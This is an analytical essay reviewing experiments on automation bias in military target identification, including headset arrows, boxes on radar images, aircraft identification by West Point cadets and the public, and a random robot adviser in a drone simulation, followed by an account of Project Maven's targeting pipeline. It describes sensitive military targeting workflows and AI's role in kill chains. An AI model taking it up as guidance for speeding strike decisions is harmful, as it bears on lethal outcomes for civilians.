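Warden and colleagues attribute the result to how compelling the arrow is. They argue that the more directly a cue points at something in the real world, the more likely people are to follow it when it is wrong. Their experiment supports only part of this explanation. The map was less direct, since users had to translate a view from above into the scene in front of them, yet people did almost as badly with a wrong map as with a wrong arrow. The icon differed from both because its users could compare the real object with a picture that stayed in view, while users of the arrow and the map had to remember a picture they had seen for five seconds. Keeping the reference picture beside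 a mark might therefore avoid much of the harm while still showing the location.

The 13% figure also needs some caution because it rests on about 56 trials, with only two wrong arrows for each student in the group. Noticing that an object is absent is harder than finding one that is present, and the published results do not show separately how well unaided students did when the object was missing. Part of the fall from 89% to 13% may therefore come from the harder task.

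Warden and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment with soldiers that gives better evidence on directness. The cue was right 85% of the time, and soldiers saw it either on a hand-held display or as an arrow in a headset. The headset arrow helped them more when it was right and misled them more when it pointed at something that was not a target. A soldier with a hand-held display has to look up and find the place in the scene, which means looking at some of the surroundings, and the headset arrow removes that step.

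Even so, an arrow that was wrong 17% of the time improved overall accuracy in the student experiment. Accuracy was 89% when the arrow was right and 13% when it was wrong, which averages to about 76%. Unaided search gave 65% and the icon 74%, so a designer who looked only at the averages would choose the arrow. If people's behaviour stayed the same, the icon would do better than the arrow once about 23% of cues were wrong, and unaided search would do better than the arrow at about 32%.

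The averages don't show that the remaining errors fall on the same objects. Two people who search separately and are each wrong 35% of the time, as in the unaided condition, will both be wrong in about 12% of cases if their errors are unrelated. If both see the same wrong arrow and each errs 87% of the time, both will be wrong in about 76% of those cases, so a second reviewer who sees the first reviewer's arrow adds little protection.

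### Objects beside the mark

A correct cue can also do harm by drawing attention away from everything it does not mark. This effect, which psychologists call attentional tunnelling, produces errors of omission.

In *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), Yeh and Wickens had 16 military personnel fly a simulated drone and look for camouflaged targets. The display marked some of the targets, and the marks were right either all of the time or 75% of the time. According to Warden and colleagues, this research found that cues in a headset made people less likely to detect unmarked threats, even though those threats had high priority.

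Yeh's doctoral thesis, *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (2000), separated expected from unexpected targets. Cues helped people find expected targets but drew their attention away from unexpected ones. When the cues were only partly reliable, people noticed more of the unexpected targets that appeared together with a marked object. Less reliable cues therefore made people look around more, although they also gave worse guidance.

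In the thesis, Yeh also found that neither image realism nor interactivity directly influenced trust. The evidence that people follow wrong cues more is stronger for cues placed directly on an object than for lifelike images. In another military study that Warden and colleagues cite, a more immersive three-dimensional display helped with tasks in the current field of view but made people worse at detecting events outside it.

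A box around a suspected launcher could likewise lead a drone analyst to overlook an ambulance pulling in behind it.

### Cues on real radar images

See and colleagues, working for the US Air Force, used radar images of a real Scud launcher at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Iraq had fired Scud ballistic missiles from trucks in the 1991 Gulf War, and the researchers note no evidence that US forces destroyed a single mobile launcher. The images came from synthetic aperture radar, which builds a detailed picture from echoes collected as the aircraft moves and shows vehicles as clusters of bright spots. The launcher was 43 feet (13 metres) long. Near it stood a communications van and a German truck that shared some of the launcher's features but was about 14 feet shorter.

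Twelve observers each looked for the launcher in 180 images, once without cues and once with four boxes that a detection program had drawn. They clicked on the launcher's position and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. They could switch the boxes off or choose an object outside them.

Overall, observers found the launcher in 79% of the images both with and without the boxes, and took about 5.5 seconds either way. They were also equally able to tell the launcher from the other vehicles, on a measure that allows for guessing. But with the boxes, their average confidence rose from 4.1 to 4.4. It rose most among scattered trees, the hardest background, from 3.1 to 3.8, while accuracy there went from 63% to 62%.

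See and colleagues then divided the images by what the boxes had marked. The figures are the percentage of images in which observers found the launcher.

| Objects inside the boxes | Open ground | Tree line | Scattered trees | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No boxes shown | 95 | 80 | 63 | 79 |
| No vehicles (all four boxes wrong) | 100 | 61 | 51 | 71 |
| Launcher and truck | 95 | 91 | 53 | 80 |
| Launcher, truck and van | 86 | 96 | 82 | 88 |

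When all four boxes were wrong, observers made more mistakes on average than they did without any boxes, even though they seem to have sensed that something was wrong. They were slower and much less confident on these images than on the other images with boxes.

A weakness of this comparison is that the 79% covers all 180 images, whereas the 71% covers only the 60 in which the program's boxes had missed every vehicle. Those images may have been harder for people too, which would account for some of the difference. The 88% for the best boxes may also partly reflect easier images. The comparison between 79% with boxes and 79% without them is sounder because it uses the same images.

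On open ground, wrong boxes did no harm, and people did worst when the boxes marked all three vehicles, plausibly because observers could already see the vehicles and only had to decide which was the launcher. The boxes marked where a vehicle might be, but not what kind of vehicle it was, because the program's classifier had too few training images to work. Near trees, the vehicles were harder to find, and correct boxes were more useful. An aid that helps an analyst find objects may not help identify them, yet it can still make the analyst more confident in the identification.

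The type of image may matter too. In the experiments that See and colleagues review, aids for infrared images of ships improved accuracy. In one experiment, the gain was greatest when the aid was highly accurate and the image was badly distorted. The boxes on radar images gave no overall gain, but they only marked possible locations, while the ship aids showed possible identities. The difference in results may therefore come from the task rather than the sensor.

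### False alarms, misses and trust

A detection program usually scores each object and marks those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the program miss fewer targets but raise more false alarms. See and colleagues report that relaxing the criteria in a fully automatic system often produced so many false alarms that it did more harm than good, which is one reason designers in the 1990s expected to keep a person in the process.

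Too many false alarms can cancel the benefit of a cue. In a 1986 radar experiment by Jauer and colleagues, which See and colleagues review, people designated the right target 67% of the time without help. Their accuracy was still 67% with an aid that gave three false alarms per image, but it rose to 90% with one false alarm and 93% with none. Fulkerson's 1980 experiment also used radar images, and its aid always marked the true target along with one, four or eight false alarms. Only the version with one false alarm gave a significant improvement over unaided search, although it was not significantly better than the version with four.

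Warden and colleagues write that people adjust their trust when a machine becomes less reliable, but respond more strongly to false alarms than to misses. This is probably because false alarms are easier to discover. The user looks at the object the machine has marked and can see that it is not a target, but learns of a miss only by searching the unmarked area or when someone else finds the target later.

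It also makes sense for users to respond differently to the two errors, by checking each marked object more carefully after many false alarms and spending more time on the unmarked parts of the image after many misses. An analyst who has seen only false alarms may come to doubt the marks while still assuming that unmarked objects are harmless.

Users' opinions of an aid do not always match its effect on their performance. After Fulkerson's experiment, participants said that more than four false alarms were distracting, but that too few were disconcerting. They were most comfortable with a moderate number, but they performed significantly better than without help only when there was one false alarm. Perhaps a few false alarms reassured them that the program's threshold was not so high that it missed real targets.

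In 1991, Becker, Hayes and Gorman asked people to judge the tactical value of 16 simulated target-finding aids for infrared images. After rating each image, participants saw the targets' true positions, so they could learn about misses as well as false alarms. They gave better ratings to aids that found more targets and raised fewer false alarms. Once false alarms were rare, finding more targets improved the ratings more than removing the last false alarms did. This suggests that people can give misses due weight when they see what the machine missed.

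Trust also depends on what people expected beforehand. Warden and colleagues note that people who assume a machine will be almost perfect forgive its errors less readily than they would forgive a person's. The same expectation can thus produce automation bias before the first visible error and algorithm aversion after it. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues compare how people react to wrong advice and to missing advice when automation first fails after working correctly many times.

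### From the laboratory to real targeting

The samples are small, with 12 observers in the radar experiment, 16 military personnel in the drone simulation, 18 people in the sensor-to-shooter task and 56 students in the headset study. They are large enough to detect big effects, such as the difference between 89% and 13%, but not to give precise error rates for a military unit. People tend to follow wrong cues and overlook unmarked objects, and because these findings recur across different tasks, they deserve more confidence than any single percentage.

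Students may also be poor stand-ins for trained analysts. Warden and colleagues point out that their participants had to compare each object with a picture they had just seen, whereas experienced searchers remember well what a typical weapon looks like. An analyst who knows launchers well would probably catch more than 13% of wrong arrows. But this advantage shrinks when the target is one particular vehicle that differs from others only in its length, which is closer to the students' task. In the experiments with military participants, cues also misled people and narrowed their attention, so training does not seem to remove either problem.

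Targets were far more common in the laboratory than in most surveillance. Every radar image contained a launcher, and observers never had to decide that there was nothing to attack. In surveillance, a program might instead scan 10,000 vehicles, of which 10 are launchers. If it detects 90% of the launchers and wrongly marks 1% of the other vehicles, it will mark 9 launchers and about 100 other vehicles, so only about 8% of its marks will be right. An experiment in which 83% of cues are right cannot show how analysts would treat such a list. They might dismiss nearly everything on it, including the launchers.

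The laboratory results may understate the risk of missed errors with a system that is nearly always right. Warden and colleagues note that people are often less likely to catch a machine's errors the more reliable it is. Their students had been explicitly warned and met wrong cues every few minutes. An operator who has had no warning and has seen months of correct output may be less alert.

Nobody died because of a wrong answer in these experiments. Real consequences could make people more careful, or quicker to fire if they believed, as the crew of the Vincennes did, that they were under attack. Students in the headset study received course credit but no feedback on their answers, so they had little chance to learn how often the cue was wrong. They also worked alone, whereas several people may review a real target.

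Participants usually saw the cue before forming their own view, so someone who answered wrongly after a wrong cue might have been right without it or wrong anyway. Researchers can distinguish these cases for each person only in experiments where participants answer before seeing the cue and can then revise their answer.

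## Identification experiments: who changes their mind when a machine disagrees

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, first unaided and then after seeing advice. A later study repeated the task with cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, who followed wrong advice less than half as often as other young people did. Another team used a similar design in a simulated drone campaign, where most participants changed their minds when a robot contradicted them, although its advice was random.

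### The aircraft task

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They could tell by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. Everyone began with five practice rounds with a clear view, no time limit and immediate feedback.

Participants then completed ten test rounds, in which they had either 10 or 7 seconds and could see only part of the aircraft. In the five easier rounds, enough of each feature was visible to determine the answer. In the five harder rounds, an obstruction could hide a feature completely.

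After the first answer, a supposed team member offered an identification. The participant read that this adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and that it either had "undergone extensive testing and training" for such conditions or was "still undergoing testing". The participant then saw the first answer again and could keep it or change it. In about one round in nine no advice arrived, and the first answer stood.

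The experimenters randomly chose the adviser, its description and whether the advice was correct, so the advice was right about half the time, even when the adviser was described as extensively tested.

Most people found the task hard. Participants averaged 53% correct in the practice rounds, where guessing would have given 50%. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by accepting advice from a system that has supposedly passed many tests, so a changed answer does not by itself show automation bias.

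### Knowledge of AI

Participants changed 23% of their answers after receiving advice. When the adviser was an AI, those who had got every practice round wrong changed more than 25% of their answers, while those with a perfect practice score changed 18%. The description of the adviser had a small effect. Participants changed their answers most often for a well-tested human analyst, but when the adviser was still in testing, they changed them more often for the AI than for the human. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may prefer even an unfinished algorithm to an analyst who is only partly trained.

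Their main result concerns AI background, their index of a person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. They expected a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this theory, people who know nothing about AI distrust it, people who know a little rely on it too much, and people who know a lot rely on it about as much as they should.

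After advice from an AI, the predicted share of changed answers was roughly 20% for people with the least AI background. It rose to a peak of roughly 25% as background increased, then fell to roughly 16% for those with the most.

These percentages combine changes for the better with changes for the worse, so they cannot show who relied on AI too much. The people with the most AI background changed their answers less often than the beginners, whom Horowitz and Kahn describe as slightly averse to algorithms, so by that measure alone the experts were the most averse. Better evidence comes from participants who had done poorly during practice. Among those with little AI background, about half of the changes made on an AI's advice corrected a wrong answer, and the rest replaced a right one. Among those with the most background, nearly 70% of such changes were corrections. People who knew more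 about AI seem to have been more selective about when to follow it.

The upper end of the curve is based on few people. Only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, and nobody scored above 0.86 on an index that runs to 1. The 16% appears to be a prediction for a score of 1. At 0.86, the published equation gives about 19%, close to where the curve began. The rise in reliance among people with some knowledge is therefore better supported than the fall among experts. Knowing a person's AI background also does little to predict their decisions, since the equation performs barely better than the overall average.

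### Cadets compared with the public

Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025 and published the results in 2026. The cadets came from a compulsory international relations course, and 45% of those invited completed the survey, for a tiny amount of course credit. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people from the original nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

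The researchers measured automation bias only in the easier rounds with an AI adviser, because participants in those rounds could check the advice against the picture. They counted a case whenever a participant changed an answer to match wrong advice, which is an error of commission.

| | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to match wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
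| Predicted rate after statistical adjustment | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The two pairs of percentages differ mainly because they have different denominators. The first pair divides by all the trials counted, including those in which the AI was right and nobody could have followed wrong advice. The adjusted pair covers only trials with wrong advice. The difference is easy to reproduce. If half of the trials had wrong advice, there were about 258 for the cadets and 796 for the public, and

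20/258 ≈ 8% and 143/796 ≈ 18%.

Adjusting for AI background, trust in AI, practice score, age and sex therefore made little difference. The second pair is the one to quote for how often wrong advice misled people. Its 95% confidence intervals are 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even though the cadets' figure is based on only 20 errors.

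The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of practice rounds right against 52% for the public. This makes their result more impressive in one respect, because wrong advice can spoil only an answer that was right to begin with, and the cadets probably had more of those.

### What the "algorithm aversion" figure measures

Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the public's. They conclude that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice, and that training had not made the cadets more willing to accept correct advice. These conclusions are doubtful because of the trials the percentages seem to include.

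According to the paper's description, the test for automation bias looked at cases where the AI contradicted the first answer. But the trial counts are too high for that. Each participant had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved an AI. The expected number of easier rounds with AI advice is therefore

236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524 for the cadets, and
702 × 5 × 4/9 = 1,560 for the public.

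The reported totals, 516 and 1,592, are close to these figures. Trials in which the AI contradicted the participant would come to only about half as many. The totals thus appear to include people whose first answer already agreed with the AI. If so, the coding worked like this:

| First answer | AI's advice | Response | Apparent coding | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Kept | Algorithm aversion | The person agreed with the AI |
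| Wrong | Right | Kept | Algorithm aversion | The person refused a correction |
| Wrong | Right | Changed | Correct use | The person accepted a correction |
| Right | Wrong | Changed | Automation bias | The AI misled the person |
| Right | Wrong | Kept | Correct rejection | The person resisted an error |
| Wrong | Wrong | Kept | Correct rejection | The person and the AI made the same mistake |

A participant who identified every aircraft correctly without help would count as averse in every trial where the advice was right, or about half of all trials. The reported 44% and 45% are close to that ceiling.

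Assuming that first answers were right as often in these rounds as during practice allows a rough correction. The cadets would already have been right in about 199 of their 258 trials with correct advice. Subtracting these from the 229 trials that the paper counts as aversion leaves about 30 in which a cadet refused a correction, or 6% of all the trials counted. The same calculation for the public leaves about 304, or 19%. The gap is partly because the cadets made fewer mistakes for the AI to correct.

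These are estimates, since people were probably less accurate under time pressure than in practice. But they show that the groups could differ greatly even with nearly equal percentages. To settle this, the researchers would need to count separately the trials in which correct advice contradicted a wrong first answer. Even then, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge, someone who keeps a first answer may do so out of confidence in it rather than distrust of the machine.

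This problem does not affect the finding that cadets followed wrong advice less often, because someone who changes a right answer to match wrong advice has been misled.

### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues think that military education and familiarity with AI may explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. Cadets learn about AI at West Point, and they scored higher than the public on every measure of AI background. Yet neither AI background nor trust in AI significantly predicted who followed wrong advice once the researchers controlled for group. Something else about the cadets may have mattered more, such as careful habits, selection for the academy or effort on the task. The researchers also tested only for a linear effect of AI background, so they could have missed a curved relationship like the one Horowitz and Kahn reported.

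The cadets were more enthusiastic than the public about AI's benefits and more worried about its dangers. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than people, while in the public sample more people agreed than disagreed. The two groups' combined trust scores were nearly the same, though, at 0.61 for the cadets and 0.59 for the public.

Cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well tested the adviser was. They changed 8.5% of their answers when the text described extensive testing and 4.6% when it described an adviser still in testing, while the public responded almost equally to both descriptions. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference to the cadets. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response to the testing descriptions as a sign of well-calibrated trust. That response was sensible given what the cadets were told,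 but the descriptions were unrelated to how often the advice was right. An officer who relies on a manufacturer's account of its testing could go wrong in the same way.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time AI tools had become much more common. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft by its wings and tail does not require knowledge of technology. That is true of participants' first answers, but less obviously true of their decisions about whether to follow an AI. The public sample also came from nine countries and was 57% female, while the cadets attended one academy and were 28% female.

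Experienced target analysts might do better than cadets because they know the equipment, or worse because a system that has been right for months has made them less watchful. The experiment could not test the second possibility because half the advice was wrong. It also could not test errors of omission, in which people overlook something when a machine gives no advice, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers. Errors of this kind were at issue in the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026.

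An individual's resistance to bad advice may also make little difference if the organisation requires staff to follow it. Kahn and colleagues point out that standing procedures can instruct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The training of the Patriot crews in 2003 came close to doing so.

### A robot that disagrees at random

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, describe two experiments in which people deferred to a machine much more readily. The participants, 135 students in the first experiment and 423 American adults recruited online in the second, took part in a simulated drone campaign. They first saw pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction a drone strike causes. They were also warned that sparing an enemy would lead to civilian deaths, so never firing was not a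 safe choice.

In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial photographs of buildings, each for about two-thirds of a second. A tick on a photograph meant enemies and a wavy line meant civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried.

The participant answered "enemy" or "ally" and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A robot then gave its own identification, and the participant answered and rated their confidence again. After the robot commented on this second answer, the participant either fired a missile or withdrew.

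The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes and that the decisions were theirs. It did not analyse the pictures. It agreed with the participant's first answer in half of the trials and disagreed in the other half, regardless of whether that answer was right. Participants did not learn during the task whether their decisions were correct.

| | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
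| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Right answers after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Decisions to fire or withdraw that went against the first answer, when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

Because there were only two possible answers, a robot that disagreed with a student was right exactly when the student was wrong. The students were right 72% of the time, so a robot that contradicted them at random would be right in only about 28% of cases, and switching to its answer was usually a mistake.

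The fall in accuracy applies only to trials in which the robot disagreed. When it agreed, participants kept their answers about 98% of the time, so their accuracy hardly changed. Across all trials, accuracy fell from 72% to about 63% for the students and from 65% to about 53% for the online group.

The robot's agreement had a less visible effect. People who kept an answer the robot had agreed with became about 16 points more confident on average, although the agreement was random and gave them no new information. In a real strike, a commander might mistake this added confidence for independent confirmation.

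Participants who reversed their answers had been less confident at the start (about 50 out of 100) than those who kept them (about 66). Holbrook and colleagues found in both experiments that people were less likely to reverse a correct answer than a wrong one, and less likely to switch from "ally" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "ally". This reluctance to switch towards killing suggests that they took the scenario seriously. It also means that people might resist a machine that wrongly identifies civilians as enemies more than one that mistakes enemies for civilians.

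Holbrook and colleagues call the result overtrust, and argue that participants might have recognised that a robot that disagreed with them half the time was faulty. But the rate of disagreement was a weak clue. If a student who is right 72% of the time works with a machine that is right 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, they will disagree in about a third of trials, or about four in 12. The students saw six disagreements in 12, and few people could have told the difference without feedback.

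Switching was also reasonable given what the participants believed. People in the online group rated the robot's ability at 3.8 on a five-point scale and their own at 2.9, and someone who thinks an adviser is more accurate should usually follow it when they disagree. The participants mistakenly assumed that the robot was competent when nothing in its performance had shown it.

### Why the results look so different

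The 8% error rate among cadets and the 67% reversal rate among online adults measure different things. The cadets' rate covers all trials with wrong advice, including those where the cadet had already made the same mistake. The online adults' rate, from the drone experiment, covers only trials in which the robot disagreed with them, and it includes changes that corrected a mistake.

The share of all answers that people changed after advice is easier to compare. In both tasks the advice contradicted people about half the time. In the aircraft task this happened because the advice was random. If a person is right with probability p and the advice is right half the time regardless, they disagree with probability p/2 + (1 − p)/2, which is always one half. The figures marked "up to" assume that people changed their answers only when the adviser disagreed.

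| Group | Changed answers in all trials with advice | Changed answers when the adviser disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| West Point cadets, aircraft | 14% | Up to 28% |
| Adults in nine countries, aircraft | 23% | Up to 46% |
| Students, drone | About 30% | 58% |
| Online adults, drone | About 35% | 67% |

On a common scale, the gap between the two public samples is much smaller but does not disappear. The aircraft figures also include advice from human analysts. The text of the 2026 paper gives switching rates of 6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for the matched public, which are lower than the rates in its tables, and does not explain the discrepancy. If the lower rates are right, the gap between the public samples is wider.

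Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the evidence that people could consult. In the easier aircraft rounds, a careful participant could match the picture with a guide. In the drone task, the symbol had vanished and looking longer at the photograph did not help, so participants had only a faint memory to compare with the robot's claim. This agrees with Warden and colleagues' headset experiment, in which people caught more wrong cues when the reference picture stayed in view. Horowitz and Kahn's participants also changed their answers more often in the harder rounds.

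The robot's human qualities had little effect on whether participants changed their minds. Holbrook and colleagues found no difference between a life-size robot in the room and the same robot projected on a screen. In the online experiment, participants reversed 68% of disputed answers for a talking humanoid, 69% for a talking machine and 65% for a machine that showed its identifications in a text box.

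The drone experiments also did not include a human adviser, so some of the reversals may reflect a general tendency to defer to a second opinion when memory is poor. The aircraft task did include human advisers, and young people in both groups responded to them much as they did to AI. If a human colleague would have swayed the drone participants just as often, the danger is unsupported advice from any source, and replacing the machine with a person would not remove it.

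Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task does not resemble real military procedures for identifying threats, and they call for tests with soldiers and police. But most of their participants abandoned an answer they had given before hearing the robot's, so recording a first judgement does not ensure that the person will stand by it.

### What military personnel trust and approve

For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed serving officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about AI for strategic-level decisions. He used a conjoint experiment, which describes imaginary systems and randomly varies several of their features to estimate how much each one affects people's answers. He found that the officers' trust depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight considerations. His earlier article, *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024),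 reported that service members generally questioned the merits of working with AI in a hypothetical war against a country of nearly equal strength.

Such surveys show what officers want from a system before they will say they trust it, but not whether an officer with a few minutes to judge a target would notice a wrong label. Among the cadets and the young members of the public, general trust in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. People's opinion of the particular machine may matter more, since participants in the drone task who rated the robot as more intelligent deferred to it more often. But they rated it after the task, so some may have rated it highly because they had followed it.

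People may also trust a machine's information without trusting its judgement. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical decisions in military settings, one participant called the AI "useful for intel, but I do not particularly trust it for advice". No participant with a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly, although people may not realise when advice has influenced them. The Australian Army Research Centre describes simulations that recorded what participants did instead of relying on surveys alone. Its researchers concluded that people may not always give weight to a decision-support system's data, contrary to what most researchers assume.

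The largest experimental study of military personnel points towards algorithm aversion. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, used a replica of a real targeting system. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), 2,015 Israeli military personnel took part in two experiments and showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, but features that explained the system's recommendations reduced this aversion.

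Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes what appears to be the same research, which he carried out with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision-support system. The difference disappeared when the information was more detailed. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns that this is one study with clear limitations.

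The finding counts against the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a machine proposes. But approval rates don't show whether people are right to prefer one source over the other. Approving fewer of the system's strikes would be a bias against the machine if the system and the officers were equally reliable, but good judgement if the system made more mistakes. Personnel could also approve too many strikes from both sources while approving slightly fewer from the machine.

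The effect of extra detail is ambiguous for the same reason. It may have helped participants recognise sound recommendations, or it may have made all recommendations more persuasive. In the 1996 experiment with blurred silhouettes, more detail helped or hurt depending on how accurate the aid was.

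## Project Maven: from marked video to lists of proposed targets

Project Maven began in April 2017 as an attempt to mark objects on drone video. It grew into the Maven Smart System, the software that US commands now use to find targets, list them and move them towards approval. People outside the military rarely learn whether one of Maven's marks was correct, whereas experimenters know the right answer to every question they set. Much of the public evidence comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg journalist whose book *Project Maven* (2026) draws on hundreds of interviews. Kraus (2026), reviewing the book in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, notes that the project's budget is classified and raises the possibility that Manson's sources sometimes gave her a curated view.

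### Boxes on drone video

The US military was filming far more than its analysts could watch. Manson says in The Verge's *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* (2026) that analysts sometimes analysed as little as 4% of the footage. Colonel Drew Cukor, the Marine intelligence officer who ran the project until late 2021, proposed using computer vision, software that recognises objects in images. For a demonstration, a colleague paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model that put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular kind of object appeared. The deputy secretary of defense, Robert Work, approved the project and wanted working software in the field by the end of the year.

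The team met the deadline at Baledogle air base in Somalia. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson explains that the team chose Somalia because a member knew a commander there and a failure would not "ruffle so many feathers". The software examined each frame of the video separately, so if it recognised a truck in one frame but not in the next, the mark flickered on and off. It also marked nearly everything in view. The analysts found the marks distracting and soon stopped using the software, much as one would expect from the radar experiments in which too many false alarms cancelled the benefit of an aid.

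The Maven team then sent someone who understood the analysts' work, and he persuaded them to try again and adjust the display. One choice was whether to mark a person with a hollow box or a solid blob. A blob could hide something on the person's shoulder that might be a weapon, while a box lets the analyst compare the mark with the image underneath.

The project had hoped to distinguish men, women and children, but its labels were coarse. According to Manson's account in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), Microsoft, one of the companies supplying the models, at one point found finer categories too hard and used only "people" and "vehicles". Practised analysts could tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a basket of groceries, although the difference might be only three pixels. A box labelled "person" helps with the find stage but leaves most of the fix stage to the analyst.

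A live raid won over the sceptics when the software marked someone hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen. But more than half of its detections at the time were wrong, according to Kraus. Troops about to walk past those bushes might gladly accept several false alarms for one such warning, since checking a false alarm takes only a little time. But false alarms are far more dangerous if people fire on them.

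### From the video to the map

Google, an early contractor, decided not to renew its contract after its employees protested in 2018. Cukor turned to Palantir, which built the Maven Smart System to bring the military's scattered data sources together on one screen. The system has about 179 data feeds, including drone video, satellite images, radar and intercepted signals, according to *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). Manson describes it as "Google Earth for war", a map covered in white dots. Operators can click on a dot to see details such as what the object is, its coordinates and elevation, and whether it is friendly. By March 2026 the system had more than 25,000 accounts, with users in every US combatant command.

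The truck behind the farm building would pass through the system roughly as follows:

1. Computer vision marks a vehicle in an image, and the system puts a dot on the map.
2. An operator reviews the detection and accepts or rejects it.
3. The system adds information from other feeds, ranks the target and suggests a weapon.
4. Staff click through the remaining steps, and someone with the authority to do so decides whether an attack would be lawful and should go ahead.
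5. The order goes to the unit that will fire.

The truck is not formally a target until the legal decision is made. This distinction mattered in 2022, when the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to help Ukraine. The Americans sent the Ukrainians "points of interest" to avoid becoming a direct participant in the war. These contained almost everything except the formal decision, and the Ukrainians could use them much like target nominations. The Americans sent 70 on some days and 267 on one day. Manson told Democracy Now! that in one case they reported a mobile missile launcher and the Ukrainians hit it 18 minutes later.

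Before Maven, people in the corps carried out six steps: they assessed the general approach, assessed the data, decided to act, communicated the decision, fired, and reported what had happened. Manson told The Verge that with Maven the corps reduced the human role to two of these steps, deciding to act and firing, while people could supervise the rest. In terms of the four functions of automation, software now acquires and analyses most of the information, but a person still chooses the action.

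Language models, which produce text, have since become part of the process. Bateman and Manson explain that these models speed up the steps around the decision but do not find targets in images. Military Times reports that Claude, a model made by Anthropic, ranks targets by strategic importance inside the system and drafts a legal justification for each strike. This moves automation further into the target stage. A lawyer who starts from a finished justification may only look for reasons to disagree with it, just as an analyst may when starting from a label.

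### Source, age and certainty

An analyst watching live video knows which drone it comes from, that it is current and how clear the picture is, and still knows all this when the software draws a hollow box around an object. The box flickered when the software recognised the object in some frames and not in others, which was irritating but gave a crude sign of uncertainty.

A dot on a map shows the operator a conclusion instead of the picture. The details Manson lists, which are only examples, are mainly about what an object is and where it is. The system's supporters say its data are better labeled than ever before and that users can examine them in depth. But a busy operator may not open information that is one or two clicks away, especially if reading it slows decisions, as it may have done in the silhouette experiments.

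Some of these details also disappeared when information left the system. Kraus reports that a point of interest often included an elevation, a time stamp and a slightly imprecise location. A Ukrainian officer with those three items could tell how old the report was, but not which sensor had produced it or how sure anyone was of the identification.

Showing a machine's confidence helps only if the confidence is justified. Military Times describes an experimental US Air Force targeting program, separate from Maven, that was right about 25% of the time in real conditions in 2021 while rating its own confidence at 90%. An operator shown that 90% figure would have been worse informed than one shown no figure. Major General Daniel Simpson called the program "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

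Connecting many sources can expose an error or spread it. Manson gives the example of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which US forces bombed in 1999 after relying on a map that still showed the embassy at its old address. Another map was correct, and someone who had doubts tried to telephone but could not reach anyone in time. A system that held both maps could warn its users that the maps differed, but one that drew only on the old map could lead to the mistaken strike sooner. The strike on a school in Minab, the gravest known error of the 2026 Iran campaign, also involved outdated records.

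### Twenty people instead of 2,000

The best-known claim for Maven's efficiency is that 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps did targeting work in 2022 that had required 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026, *Beyond Targeting*). The improvement took time, and the corps's first test of the system, in August 2020, did not go especially well.

The claim is about staff numbers, not mistakes, and much besides AI changed in the 19 years between the two operations. The starting figure of 2,000 people is also uncertain. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in remarks broadcast by Democracy Now! that planning about 1,000 targets for the same invasion took 50 to 100 people six months. That is at most a twentieth of the corps's figure, so the two probably cover different kinds of work.

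Sankar also said that in the Iran campaign one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. If that person worked 12 hours a day without a day off, 2,000 targets would leave

(14 × 12 × 60)/2,000 ≈ 5 minutes for each.

Sankar's company sells the system, and other people may also have worked on the same targets. But if the figure is even roughly right, the person who prepared the targets had little time to question what the software supplied.

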